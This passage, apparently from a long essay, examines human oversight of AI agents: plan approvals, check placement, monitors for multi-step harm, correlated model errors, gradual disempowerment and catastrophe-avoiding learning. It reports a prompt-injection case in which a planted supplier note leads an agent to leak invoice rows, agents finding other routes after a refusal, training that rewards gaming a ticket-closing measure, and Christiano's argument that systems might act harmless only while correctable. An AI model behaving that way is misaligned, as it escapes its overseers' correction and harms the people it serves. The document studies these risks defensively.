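Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, and if so, it is a good reason to ask users for one decision about a plan instead of many about its steps.

But a plan also covers more work than a prompt, which could explain the gap by itself. If a task needs sixteen prompts and users independently reject each one 3% of the time, they will reject at least one in about 39% of tasks. So users could reject plans more often than individual prompts without paying more attention to them.

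People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A programmer may want a simpler design, or realise on reading the plan that she asked for the wrong thing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use a web-browsing agent and found that the participants' idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked. Users could therefore reject 39% of plans over matters of taste and still approve one that deletes the wrong database.

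A better test would hide the same dangerous action in a plan for some people and in a single prompt for others, then compare how many in each group refuse it. Anthropic's testers saw only single prompts. Even without that test, plans have one clear advantage, because rejecting one does little harm when the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

### Where to put the checks

Designers can have an agent ask for approval of a single action, a batch of actions, a whole plan or a finished result. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the programming agent Devin stops for approval twice, first with its plan and then with the finished code.

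Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking along the way cut the average time to complete a task correctly from 265 to 229 seconds, or about 14%. Completion time fell by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, because less work had to be redone, but rose by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check also took 38% less time, since people had to consider only the most recent steps.

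The researchers placed the checks using a program that weighs the time each check takes against the expected time to find and redo mistakes. In one example, an agent's five steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, and checking, inspecting and redoing a step all take equally long. Once the first step is done, the program schedules checks after the second, third and fifth steps, so the last two run with no check between them.

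This experiment measured time, not how many dangerous actions people approved. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so people had good reason to stay alert. The program also treats everything before an approved step as correct. If the head of support approves a bad list, a later search for the fault would start in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems. The support firm should put its first check just before the commit point and add others where they save work.

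Some systems schedule reviews by the amount of work done. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent reviews its own results after a threshold such as ten tool calls or five minutes of work. This could catch a long task that is drifting off course, but it could come too late when a single call does the damage, as when PocketOS lost its database.

Experienced users often rely on interrupting the agent instead of approving each step, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. Interrupting takes less effort, but it works only if the user notices the problem before the commit point.

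### What reviewers can see

More steps give reviewers more to read, and the important fact may still be missing. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained two.

In a follow-up study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Similarly, *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found that showing an agent's work as a workflow helped people understand the process but did little to help them notice that the agent had treated a fictional place as part of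 Europe.

Splitting can also reduce false alarms. In a controlled experiment on code review, di Biase (2018) found that reviewers reported fewer non-existent problems when a large change came in separate, coherent parts. That saves time, but it doesn't mean they caught more real faults.

### Harmless steps with a harmful sum

Suppose the support agent is dealing with complaints about late parcels. It exports the complaints to a spreadsheet that includes customers' order histories. It saves the spreadsheet in a folder called "Courier issues". It then gives the courier access to the folder, which also contains photographs of damaged parcels. Each step is routine, but the courier can now read the order histories.

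If the agent shares the folder before saving the spreadsheet there, the disclosure happens when it saves the file. A reviewer who watches only for risky kinds of action, such as granting access, would miss the disclosure. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses its title to name this pattern, in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the sequence breaks a safety rule.

In one thought experiment, a serious harm needs 100 preconditions, each harmless alone, and an agent can meet them in any order. This makes the reviewer's job harder because no step is obviously the one to refuse.

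If a harmful action is split into 100 steps, each a precondition for the harm, then the last step does all the harm under Christiano's definition of the low-stakes setting. This is because the definition assumes good decisions after each step, and a system that decides well would never meet the final precondition. The task is therefore high-stakes even though its first 99 steps are low-stakes.

But waiting for the hundredth step gives the reviewer only one chance to prevent the harm, and she has to know that the other 99 preconditions are in place. If she catches 5% of the steps she should refuse, she has a 5% chance of stopping the agent. If she starts refusing once 80 preconditions are in place, she has twenty chances and, assuming independence, about a 64% chance of stopping it. However, she will also refuse some ordinary tasks that happen to meet 80 of the preconditions.

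Refusing one step may not be enough either. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the head of support blocks access to the folder, the agent may email the spreadsheet to the courier instead. She should tell the agent that the courier mustn't receive order histories by any route.

One response is to have reviewers judge the whole plan and the agent's actions so far, as well as the next step. Approving the plan alone isn't enough, because the agent may depart from it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows the problem.

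The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
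| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Also stating the combined consequence may have helped, but the data are consistent with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. It seemed to make no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, since reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version. Half of the requests were unsafe, so these volunteers were probably more suspicious than someone who sees one bad request a month.

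A program can track an agent's earlier steps more reliably than a person can. The researchers' monitor records which files the agent built from which data. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when it kept no running record. When the monitor could also block actions, one small model carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs under attack, down from 52. The number of harmless tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100.

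These results depend on complete records. When some events were missing, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 violations. The support firm would have the same problem if its agent used a courier's website that kept no log. Monitors also need to stop an agent at the right time. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 multi-step records for testing monitors, counts stopping too early as a failure, as well as stopping too late, because an early stop disrupts normal work. A monitor that follows one task also won't detect harm that builds up across many unrelated tasks.

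### When stopping halfway is worse

Refusing a step is safe only if the firm can tolerate the state that the earlier steps have left. Suppose an agent is moving 40,000 customers' addresses from an old database to a new one in eight batches of 5,000, and a person approves each batch. After three batches, 15,000 addresses are in the new database and 25,000 are in the old one. If the person refuses the fourth batch, the warehouse can't find thousands of addresses whichever database it uses, although it could find all of them before the move and would be able to again once the move finished.

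Each extra approval can prolong this state. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median wait for a review of an agent's code rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work, perhaps because the backlog grew. If each of the eight batches waited 13.5 hours, the move would take four and a half days.

The firm can avoid the problem by copying the addresses instead of moving them. The agent copies all 40,000, an engineer compares the two databases, and the warehouse switches to the new one. The firm deletes the old database a month later. Work can stop at any point without losing a parcel, as long as both databases receive any address changes in the meantime. If all the changes are within one database, an engineer can use a transaction, which applies either all of them or none.

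When a task stops early, people need to know what remains unfinished. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, includes useful questions for human reviewers: Are the wrong values correct again? Did the agent make any other change without permission? Did it complete the user's request or explicitly say that it hadn't?

### The pressure to continue

A reviewer may also reasonably accept a risk halfway through a task that they would have refused at the start. Suppose the address move is worth £1,000 to the firm, but finishing it would do £10,000 of harm if a suspected fault is real. Before the first batch, the head of support should approve the move only if the chance of a fault is below 10%. Halfway through, stopping would cost the firm £3,000, made up of £2,000 to put everything back and the lost £1,000 benefit, so finishing is better unless the chance of a fault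 is above 30%.

Deadlines and other less sensible pressures add to this one. In three trials of an early study by Zhou and colleagues, participants noticed that something had gone wrong but missed the original mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. The study didn't measure whether earlier approvals make people more willing to continue. Researchers could test that by showing some people a doubtful step at the start of a task and others the same step near the end.

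The firm can reduce the pressure by deciding before the first approval what would make it stop, and by showing beside each request what it would take to go back. It can also give the final decision to somebody who didn't approve the earlier steps. For the bulk deletion, that could be an engineer who first sees the list on day 29, along with any complaints from customers who couldn't log in.

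## Can many cheap errors add up to irreversible harm?

Checks on single tasks can miss harm that builds up over thousands of them. Christiano raised this problem when he defined the low-stakes setting in 2021. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government takes thousands of days of tiny steps. No AI system could seize control there overnight, but AI could still do enormous damage through a thousand small changes if people didn't understand them.

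The support firm could therefore keep every record restorable and every refund capped, and still end up in a position it would never have chosen. Many errors may share a cause and occur together. The overseer may not recognize that the results are bad, so nobody corrects them. Or the firm may come to depend so heavily on its agent that going back would be far more disruptive than any of the steps that led there.

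### The same mistake in every copy

Suppose a payments company runs one agent for each of 10,000 small shops. The agents are all copies of the same model, and each makes a £10 mistake on average one day in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 shops have one each day, and the number nearly always stays between 70 and 130. A repair team that can fix 200 mistakes a day clears them by the evening.

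Now suppose the mistakes come from a shared fault that affects every copy on one day in a hundred. The average is still 10,000 mistakes, or £100,000, every hundred days. But the mistakes now arrive together, so the team needs 50 days to clear them. If each unrepaired mistake costs its shop another £1 a day, the wait adds about £250,000. The shared fault is also harder to detect in a trial, since a 50-day trial has a 61% chance of showing no mistakes.

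Using different models only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers may be tempting to anyone, but whatever the cause, shared errors are a problem for a firm that relies on one model to catch another's mistakes.

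The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. A single wrong rejection does little harm when the applicant can try elsewhere, but a mistake that all 20 firms share could keep someone out of a profession. The 20% figure overstates the harm because every firm had the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it.

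### Errors that nobody can see

People can correct a bad result only after somebody recognises it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why this may fail with very capable systems. Developers can fix a fault and check the fix if a person can read a record of what the system did and tell whether it was wrong. But when a system is smarter than its overseer, its mistakes may be too subtle for the overseer to catch, in which case developers have no reliable answers to train it on.

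A much simpler system can cause the same trouble if its overseer measures the wrong thing. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that machine learning will help people pursue goals they can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, more than the goals they care about, such as preventing crime. He expects people to improve their measures for a while, but thinks this will get harder as the systems become more complex.

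Suppose the support firm trains its agent to close tickets, and a ticket closes if the customer doesn't write back. Helpful replies solve 70% of problems and close 70% of tickets. Long, confusing replies solve only 50% of problems but close 90% of tickets, because many customers give up. Training will favour the confusing style. At 2,000 requests a day, this leaves 400 more customers with unsolved problems each day. If each costs the firm £5 in lost business, the firm loses £730,000 a year while its main measure improves.

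Christiano's regret bound gives no protection here, because it assumes that the training signal is right on average. As the agent learns the confusing style, its regret measured by closed tickets shrinks, even though the harm measured by solved problems grows every day. Retraining more often usually limits the damage from an error, but here it only teaches the agent the bad style sooner. Random audits don't help either if the auditors also count closed tickets as successes.

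Something similar could happen with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to real conversations in which the AI might have weakened a person's own judgment or control. Training a model on such ratings could therefore reward this behaviour. Some users might have changed their minds later, but a training process that used only their first ratings wouldn't take that into account.

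Westover and Khandelwal helped write a Redwood Research blog post that sets out a more general "alignment drift hypothesis". The hypothesis is that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select modifications that appear aligned by fixed, unreliable measures. The ticket example shows how this could happen, but not that it usually does. A firm that keeps looking for flaws in its measures has a better chance of avoiding this drift.

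### When going back becomes expensive

Suppose each of the firm's 2,000 daily requests would take a person six minutes, so answering them all by hand would take 25 full-time staff. After introducing the agent, the firm stops replacing people who leave. Reversing any one departure costs about £4,000 while most of the staff are still there, because a new recruit can learn from them. Reversing all 25 would cost more than £100,000, because nobody would be left to train the recruits, and customers would wait while the firm worked out its refund rules again.

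Dependence also makes errors that used to be minor more harmful. When 25 people could take over, an agent that stopped working for a day caused some overtime, but now that nobody can, the same failure stops all customer support. In Christiano's terms, ρ has grown even though the agent has no new permissions.

The people who stay may also lose skills. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an analysis of medical training, points out that each act of delegation can be reasonable while the skill fades from lack of practice. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that AI help improved results on tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but that people then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern in logic puzzles, where cheaper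 help also led people to ask for more. But people who asked for help may have been weaker at the puzzles anyway, so Liu's randomised trials are the better evidence.

Neither experiment tested people on a job they had done for years. The best-known study that did covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland who check the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results of 1,443 examinations they did without AI. They found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

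Critics have good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several, including differences between the two groups of patients. The average number of growths found per examination also didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at finding them. So there is little firm evidence of lost skill in real workplaces so far. But even if workers keep their skills, the support firm can lose its experts by not replacing them.

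Delegation to AI on a much larger scale might be impossible to reverse. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Christiano compared this to hiring 100 billion employees. If they turned out untrustworthy, people would have nobody else to delegate to, and the employees could stop any attempt to replace them.

### From one firm to a society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that society could lose control in this way even if no AI system tries to seize power. They claim that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and people have less power to object. Competition pushes each firm towards replacing its staff, because a firm that keeps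 its staff may lose business to rivals that don't.

Trying to fix one problem can also make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. They expect such effects to reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them.

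This argument is about the future, and critics have disputed several of its steps. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes, that people would still own the companies and machines, so the income from AI would go to them. He accepts that this could leave a few people with most of the power, but he thinks it unlikely that everyone would lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals people didn't want. He also argues that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn what was happening and have strong reasons to stop it, and that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

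In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leaves out feedback that would slow it, such as protests and political conflict. People have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and he expects them to do so again, perhaps before AI becomes very capable.

Both critics give good reasons to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But people can respond to a gradual problem only if they notice it while reversing it is still practical. Davidson himself describes a version that he finds more convincing than he expected, in which competition rewards people who hand more control to somewhat misaligned AI systems, and many of these people prefer systems that play down the danger. The truth about the danger would be available, but too few people would act on it.

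### A good record on cheap decisions

Suppose the support agent issues 100,000 refunds without a mistake. By the rule of three, its error rate on refunds is then probably below 0.003%. If the firm let it approve a £2 million payment to a supplier and the same error rate applied, the expected loss would be at most £60, which would seem a strong reason to trust the agent.

The calculation assumes that the agent treats a large payment like a small refund. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is reliable on refunds but would get the large payment wrong. An agent with this flaw would produce the same perfect record as one without it, so after 100,000 refunds the chance of the flaw is still 1%, and the expected loss is £20,000.

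Lack of experience could cause such a flaw, because large payments are rarer than refunds and involve different documents, so the proxy has seen fewer examples. In 2019, Christiano described a more worrying cause, which is that training might produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would do best by being useful and looking harmless while people can still correct it. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure, it would have less reason to behave well. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but said he didn't know how often it would.

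Models do sometimes behave differently in tests and in real use, as the sandbox evaluations showed, but his argument is not itself a test result. He also identifies an awkward side effect of making errors low-stakes, which is that people who correct every small failure quickly may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them about a large one. The firm should therefore treat a new level of risk almost like a new job and test the agent on realistic large payments that can't go through, though this can't rule out an agent that recognises the test.

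### Ways to limit the total

A firm can limit the combined effect of many small changes as well as the size of each one. Suppose an AI agent may change the delivery charge by up to 0.1% at a time. After 1,000 increases, a £5 charge becomes £13.58, though no customer would have noticed any single step. If the firm also requires approval for any charge more than 10% above the original £5, the agent can make only 95 increases before it needs approval. The firm must always compare the new charge with the original, because a limit that resets every month would allow the same drift more slowly.

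Such a limit covers only what the firm thought to measure, so it wouldn't have caught the confusing replies. Kulveit and colleagues expect society-wide limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the limits reduce AI's benefits, and firms and countries will have reasons to get around them.

Reviews by outsiders are better at finding errors that don't show up in the usual measures. Every three months, someone who doesn't report to the head of support could phone 200 randomly chosen customers and ask whether the agent solved their problem. If 90% of tickets are closed but only 50% of problems are solved, a sample of 200 will show the gap, since its margin of error is about seven percentage points. At ten minutes each, the calls take about 33 hours. The firm should keep the answers out of the agent's training data, or the agent may learn to get good survey answers without solving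 customers' problems.

This works because customers know whether their lamp arrived. It is much less useful for decisions whose results nobody can judge for years, or at all. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking quantities such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but accept that people often lack an outside standard for judging whether a whole economy or culture still serves them.

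Using several models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together), they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. In one set of 1,000 cases φ was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18. However many similar models Kohli added, the panel could never be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, where independent judges would have all been wrong in fewer than one. Many of the cases were ones that people also disagree about, so the models' errors may be less closely related on clearer questions. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that even 32 models were worth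 only about two independent judges on similar tasks.

A panel of models that votes can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best one alone answered 90.5%. By contrast, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of models checking product data for online shops did better than any of its members. Their errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families.

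These correlations show roughly how much a second reviewer would help the support firm. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.34, both would miss about 4%, and with 0.53, about 6%. A second model from another company is therefore probably worth adding, but the firm should test how often the two miss the same bad action before relying on it.

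The firm can limit its dependence on the agent by practising working without it. Answering 5% of requests by hand takes staff ten hours a day, a little more than one full-time job, and keeps some people able to train others. The firm should also switch the agent off completely for a day now and then. If it has eight support staff left, they can answer about 640 requests that day, leaving a backlog of 1,360. The firm then knows roughly how long it could cope, and can hire people while somebody is still there to teach them.

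A successful rehearsal at one firm doesn't show that every firm could stop using the model at the same time. If thousands of shops rely on the same model and it fails, they will all need the same temporary staff. A shop that keeps spare staff also has higher costs than its competitors until the model fails. Christiano expected that a large-scale effort to reduce dependence on AI might be very expensive. The cost rises with every firm that lets its last experienced people go.

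## Which decisions stay high-stakes, and what does caution cost?

A firm can limit its dependence on an agent by keeping experienced staff, but some individual decisions stay dangerous however well it prepares, because nobody can recover the loss, shrink it to an acceptable size or find the error in time. The firm has to get these decisions right before acting on them or avoid making them, and both cost money.

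### Decisions that no design makes cheap

Some tasks consist of disclosing private information. Suppose someone claiming to be a solicitor asks the support firm for a customer's order history for a court case. If they are an impostor, the firm can't undo the disclosure once they have read the reply. A sandbox that blocked the reply would also stop the firm from answering genuine requests.

A staged rollout does not make a decision low-stakes when a single error can injure somebody. A firm could try a delivery robot on one street before using it across a city, but a pedestrian it hits on that street would be hurt just as badly. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the similar example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

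In an emergency, delay can do harm. Suppose a customer writes that a heater from the firm is smoking and asks what to do. A 30-minute hold on replies protects customers from a wrong attachment, but here it could let a fire start. Asking the head of support could also take too long if she is in a meeting. But a quick wrong answer, such as telling the customer to pour water on a heater that is still plugged in, could be just as dangerous.

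Other choices come only once and have no smaller version to try. Suppose a courier offers the firm an exclusive ten-year contract and refuses a trial period. The firm can't try the contract on 5% of its deliveries first, and random audits are useless when there is only one decision to sample. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step can limit every later correction. For example, once the firm has ended its agreements with other couriers, it may have no replacement if the new one performs badly.

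The firm can make some of these decisions smaller. It could send the solicitor only the orders that matter to the case, or negotiate the right to leave the contract after a year. But the parts it can't remove this way stay high-stakes.

### Trial and error with permanent mistakes

Most learning algorithms learn which actions work by trying many of them. Their mathematical guarantees usually assume that later good results can make up for any early loss, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting. If an early loss can be permanent, trial and error can fail outright.

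An agent may have to choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to tell them apart. Every method has to guess, and learning can't help after a wrong guess. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The paper also points out that some standard measures of success miss this failure because they compare an agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so an agent there gets a perfect score.

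Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no one to ask but can always do nothing, for a reward of zero. If it acts, it can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that when situations vary widely enough, an agent that always acts on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting where the evidence shows it does harm. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, its average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. But if every situation is far from any familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting is worthwhile.

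Doing nothing is safe enough when a supplier's invoice can wait until tomorrow, but not when a customer's heater is smoking, so the theory doesn't cover the heater case.

### What a mentor changes

An agent can learn about a dangerous action by asking someone instead of trying it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

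Write μ[t] for the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that it has avoided it so far. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps is the product

μ[1] × μ[2] × … × μ[T]

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. The researchers therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps safely minus the agent's, and want regret to approach zero as T grows. In the low-stakes setting, only the average regret per decision has to shrink. They also want the agent to ask the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions.

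To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new situations. The researchers assume that if it faces situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the extra risk is at most

λ × the distance between x and x′

where λ is a fixed number. They call this local generalisation. It means that advice from a similar case is nearly as good as advice about the case itself.

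Even with this assumption, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose situations lie along a line with 10,000 sections, and a separate coin toss has decided which of two actions is safe in each section. A wrong choice carries a 0.0025% risk of catastrophe on average. Over a million decisions, the agent asks 1,000 questions, so it knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, it will be wrong about half the time, or in about 450,000 decisions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then less than one in 10,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

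The result is much better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent must also know the general family of patterns that the mentor's policy belongs to. It then works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers.
2. It picks a policy according to these weights and looks at the action that policy recommends.
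3. It asks the mentor unless the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep the weights accurate.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that total regret and the rate of asking then approach zero.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions change the situations they face later, including situations they can never leave. The agent must now earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster, and nobody resets it after a mistake. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. It proves that both the agent's shortfall and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

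Both bounds may grow only slightly more slowly than the number of decisions, T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they are T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million decisions, this is about 32,000 if n is 1 but about 534,000 if n is 10, and describing a customer's email probably takes far more than ten dimensions. An agent that asks about half its decisions saves little human attention. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

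The guarantees also require a mentor who answers every query before the agent acts. The guarantee is that the agent does almost as well as the mentor, so it is nearly worthless if the mentor approves most dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe.

The similarity requirement is equally demanding, because the agent needs a perfect measure of how far a situation is from those it has asked about. Suppose two emails ask for the same order history in the same words, but one comes from an address that differs from the customer's by a single letter. A measure based on wording would treat them as nearly identical, although one reply is routine and the other leaks the customer's data. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an open research problem. These proofs are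 a good reason for an agent to ask about unfamiliar cases, but they don't show the firm how to recognise them.

### When there is no time to ask

*Learning with catastrophes*, which Christiano first posted in 2016, describes a companion to the low-stakes problem. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. Engineers have to find catastrophic mistakes before the system makes them in real use, whereas in the low-stakes setting they can retrain the system after a mistake.

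During training, a judge can look at any record, real or invented, of what the system saw and did, and say whether it is catastrophic. The system has no time to consult the judge once it is in real use. Christiano measures the system's performance by the probability of a catastrophe and by the reward the system earns if none happens.

If engineers could check every possible situation, they could add each catastrophic response to the training data with a penalty, retrain the system, and repeat until none remained. Christiano argues that this would work with a competent learner, but there are far too many situations to check. In adversarial training, a second model looks for the dangerous situations instead. At the support firm, the second model might write emails from invented impostors. Whenever the agent sends an impostor a customer's data, engineers add the case to its training. The agent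 handles real emails only after the second model has failed to get customer data from it, say, 3,000 times in a row.

Those failures show that this adversary can't easily find a fault, but one may still exist. The rule of three would put the agent's failure rate below 0.1%, but only on emails like the adversary's, and a real impostor may try something else. Christiano thought adversarial training had serious problems and wouldn't work alone, though it might work combined with other techniques. He also warned that a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, so the judge would need AI help.

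He assumed that at least one policy avoids catastrophe in every situation. A commenter on the Alignment Forum called this a strong assumption, because if the judge looks only at outcomes, some situations end in disaster no matter what the system does. The judge could instead ask whether the system made a bad decision given the information it had. That seems the better test for the smoking heater, since a house may burn down even after perfect advice.

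### The value of waiting

When there is time, the firm can sometimes wait for more information before doing something irreversible. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why waiting is valuable. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. They showed that keeping the option open has a value of its own if people will learn more later, even for someone who cares only about average results. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry showed that people who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible options too often.

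Suppose the ten-year courier contract has an 80% chance of gaining the firm £100,000 and a 20% chance of losing it £300,000. Signing now is worth

0.8 × £100,000 − 0.2 × £300,000 = £20,000

The expected value is positive, so signing looks sensible. But suppose waiting until January costs £10,000 and shows whether the courier can cope with Christmas. The firm then signs only if the contract is good, so waiting is worth

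0.8 × £100,000 − £10,000 = £70,000

Waiting is better if it costs less than £60,000. If it costs £70,000, perhaps because the courier raises its prices in January, waiting is worth only £10,000 and the firm should sign now.

The £60,000 threshold is the probability of a bad contract times the loss from it, so the rule is the same as the one for asking the overseer: p × L > c. *PACT* (2026) uses an equivalent threshold to decide when a robot that helps people with tasks should ask a question.

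Waiting helps only if the information is good enough to change the decision. If waiting until Christmas reveals only half of the bad contracts, it is worth £40,000, which is still better than signing now. If it reveals nothing, it wastes £10,000.

Making the contract easier to leave reduces the value of waiting. If a break clause cuts the possible loss to £30,000, signing now is worth £74,000, slightly more than waiting. So if the clause costs less than £4,000, the firm would gain more by negotiating it than by watching the courier for a season.

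### What reversible design costs

Besides causing delays, caution can require spending on safeguards. Suppose an undo for refunds costs £15,000 to build and £3,000 a year to test. In the earlier refund example, the undo cut the loss from an ordinary fault from £800 to £80. With five such faults a year, it saves £3,600, which barely covers the testing. But it also cuts the loss from a fault that affects every refund from £80,000 to £8,000. If that happens once in ten years, the undo saves another £7,200 a year on average and pays for itself in about two years. Whether it is worth building therefore depends mostly on how likely a rare fault is, and the firm may never have seen one.

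Storage is often cheap by comparison. Keeping 90 nightly copies of a 200-gigabyte database, at 2p per gigabyte a month, costs £360 a month, and storing only the changes would cost less. But the copies may also keep data that customers have asked the firm to erase.

People's time can cost much more. If staff spend one minute reading each of the agent's 2,000 daily emails, at £20 an hour, the work costs about £243,000 a year. That is more than the £200,000 loss from emailing out the whole customer list, so reading every email wouldn't pay even if it prevented one such leak a year. Reading only the forty emails a day that have attachments, at two minutes each, costs about £9,700 a year. That would be worthwhile even if it stopped only one such leak in ten.

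Slower work also means that some work never gets done. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests than other users. Part of the gap may be because busier programmers choose auto mode, so 25% is only a rough guide to how much permission prompts reduce output.

Users who find a safeguard tiresome may also switch it off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A strict safeguard can therefore prevent less harm than a milder one. If a strict check catches 80% of errors but a quarter of users switch it off, it catches 60% overall, assuming those users make errors as often as everyone else. A milder check that catches 70% would catch more errors overall if everyone left it on.

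### Refusing, asking and testing

Refusal is the simplest way to handle a decision that no design can make low-stakes. Anthropic's auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. This gives strong protection against leaks, but if a firm often has good reasons to send files out, its staff may leave auto mode for everything else too.

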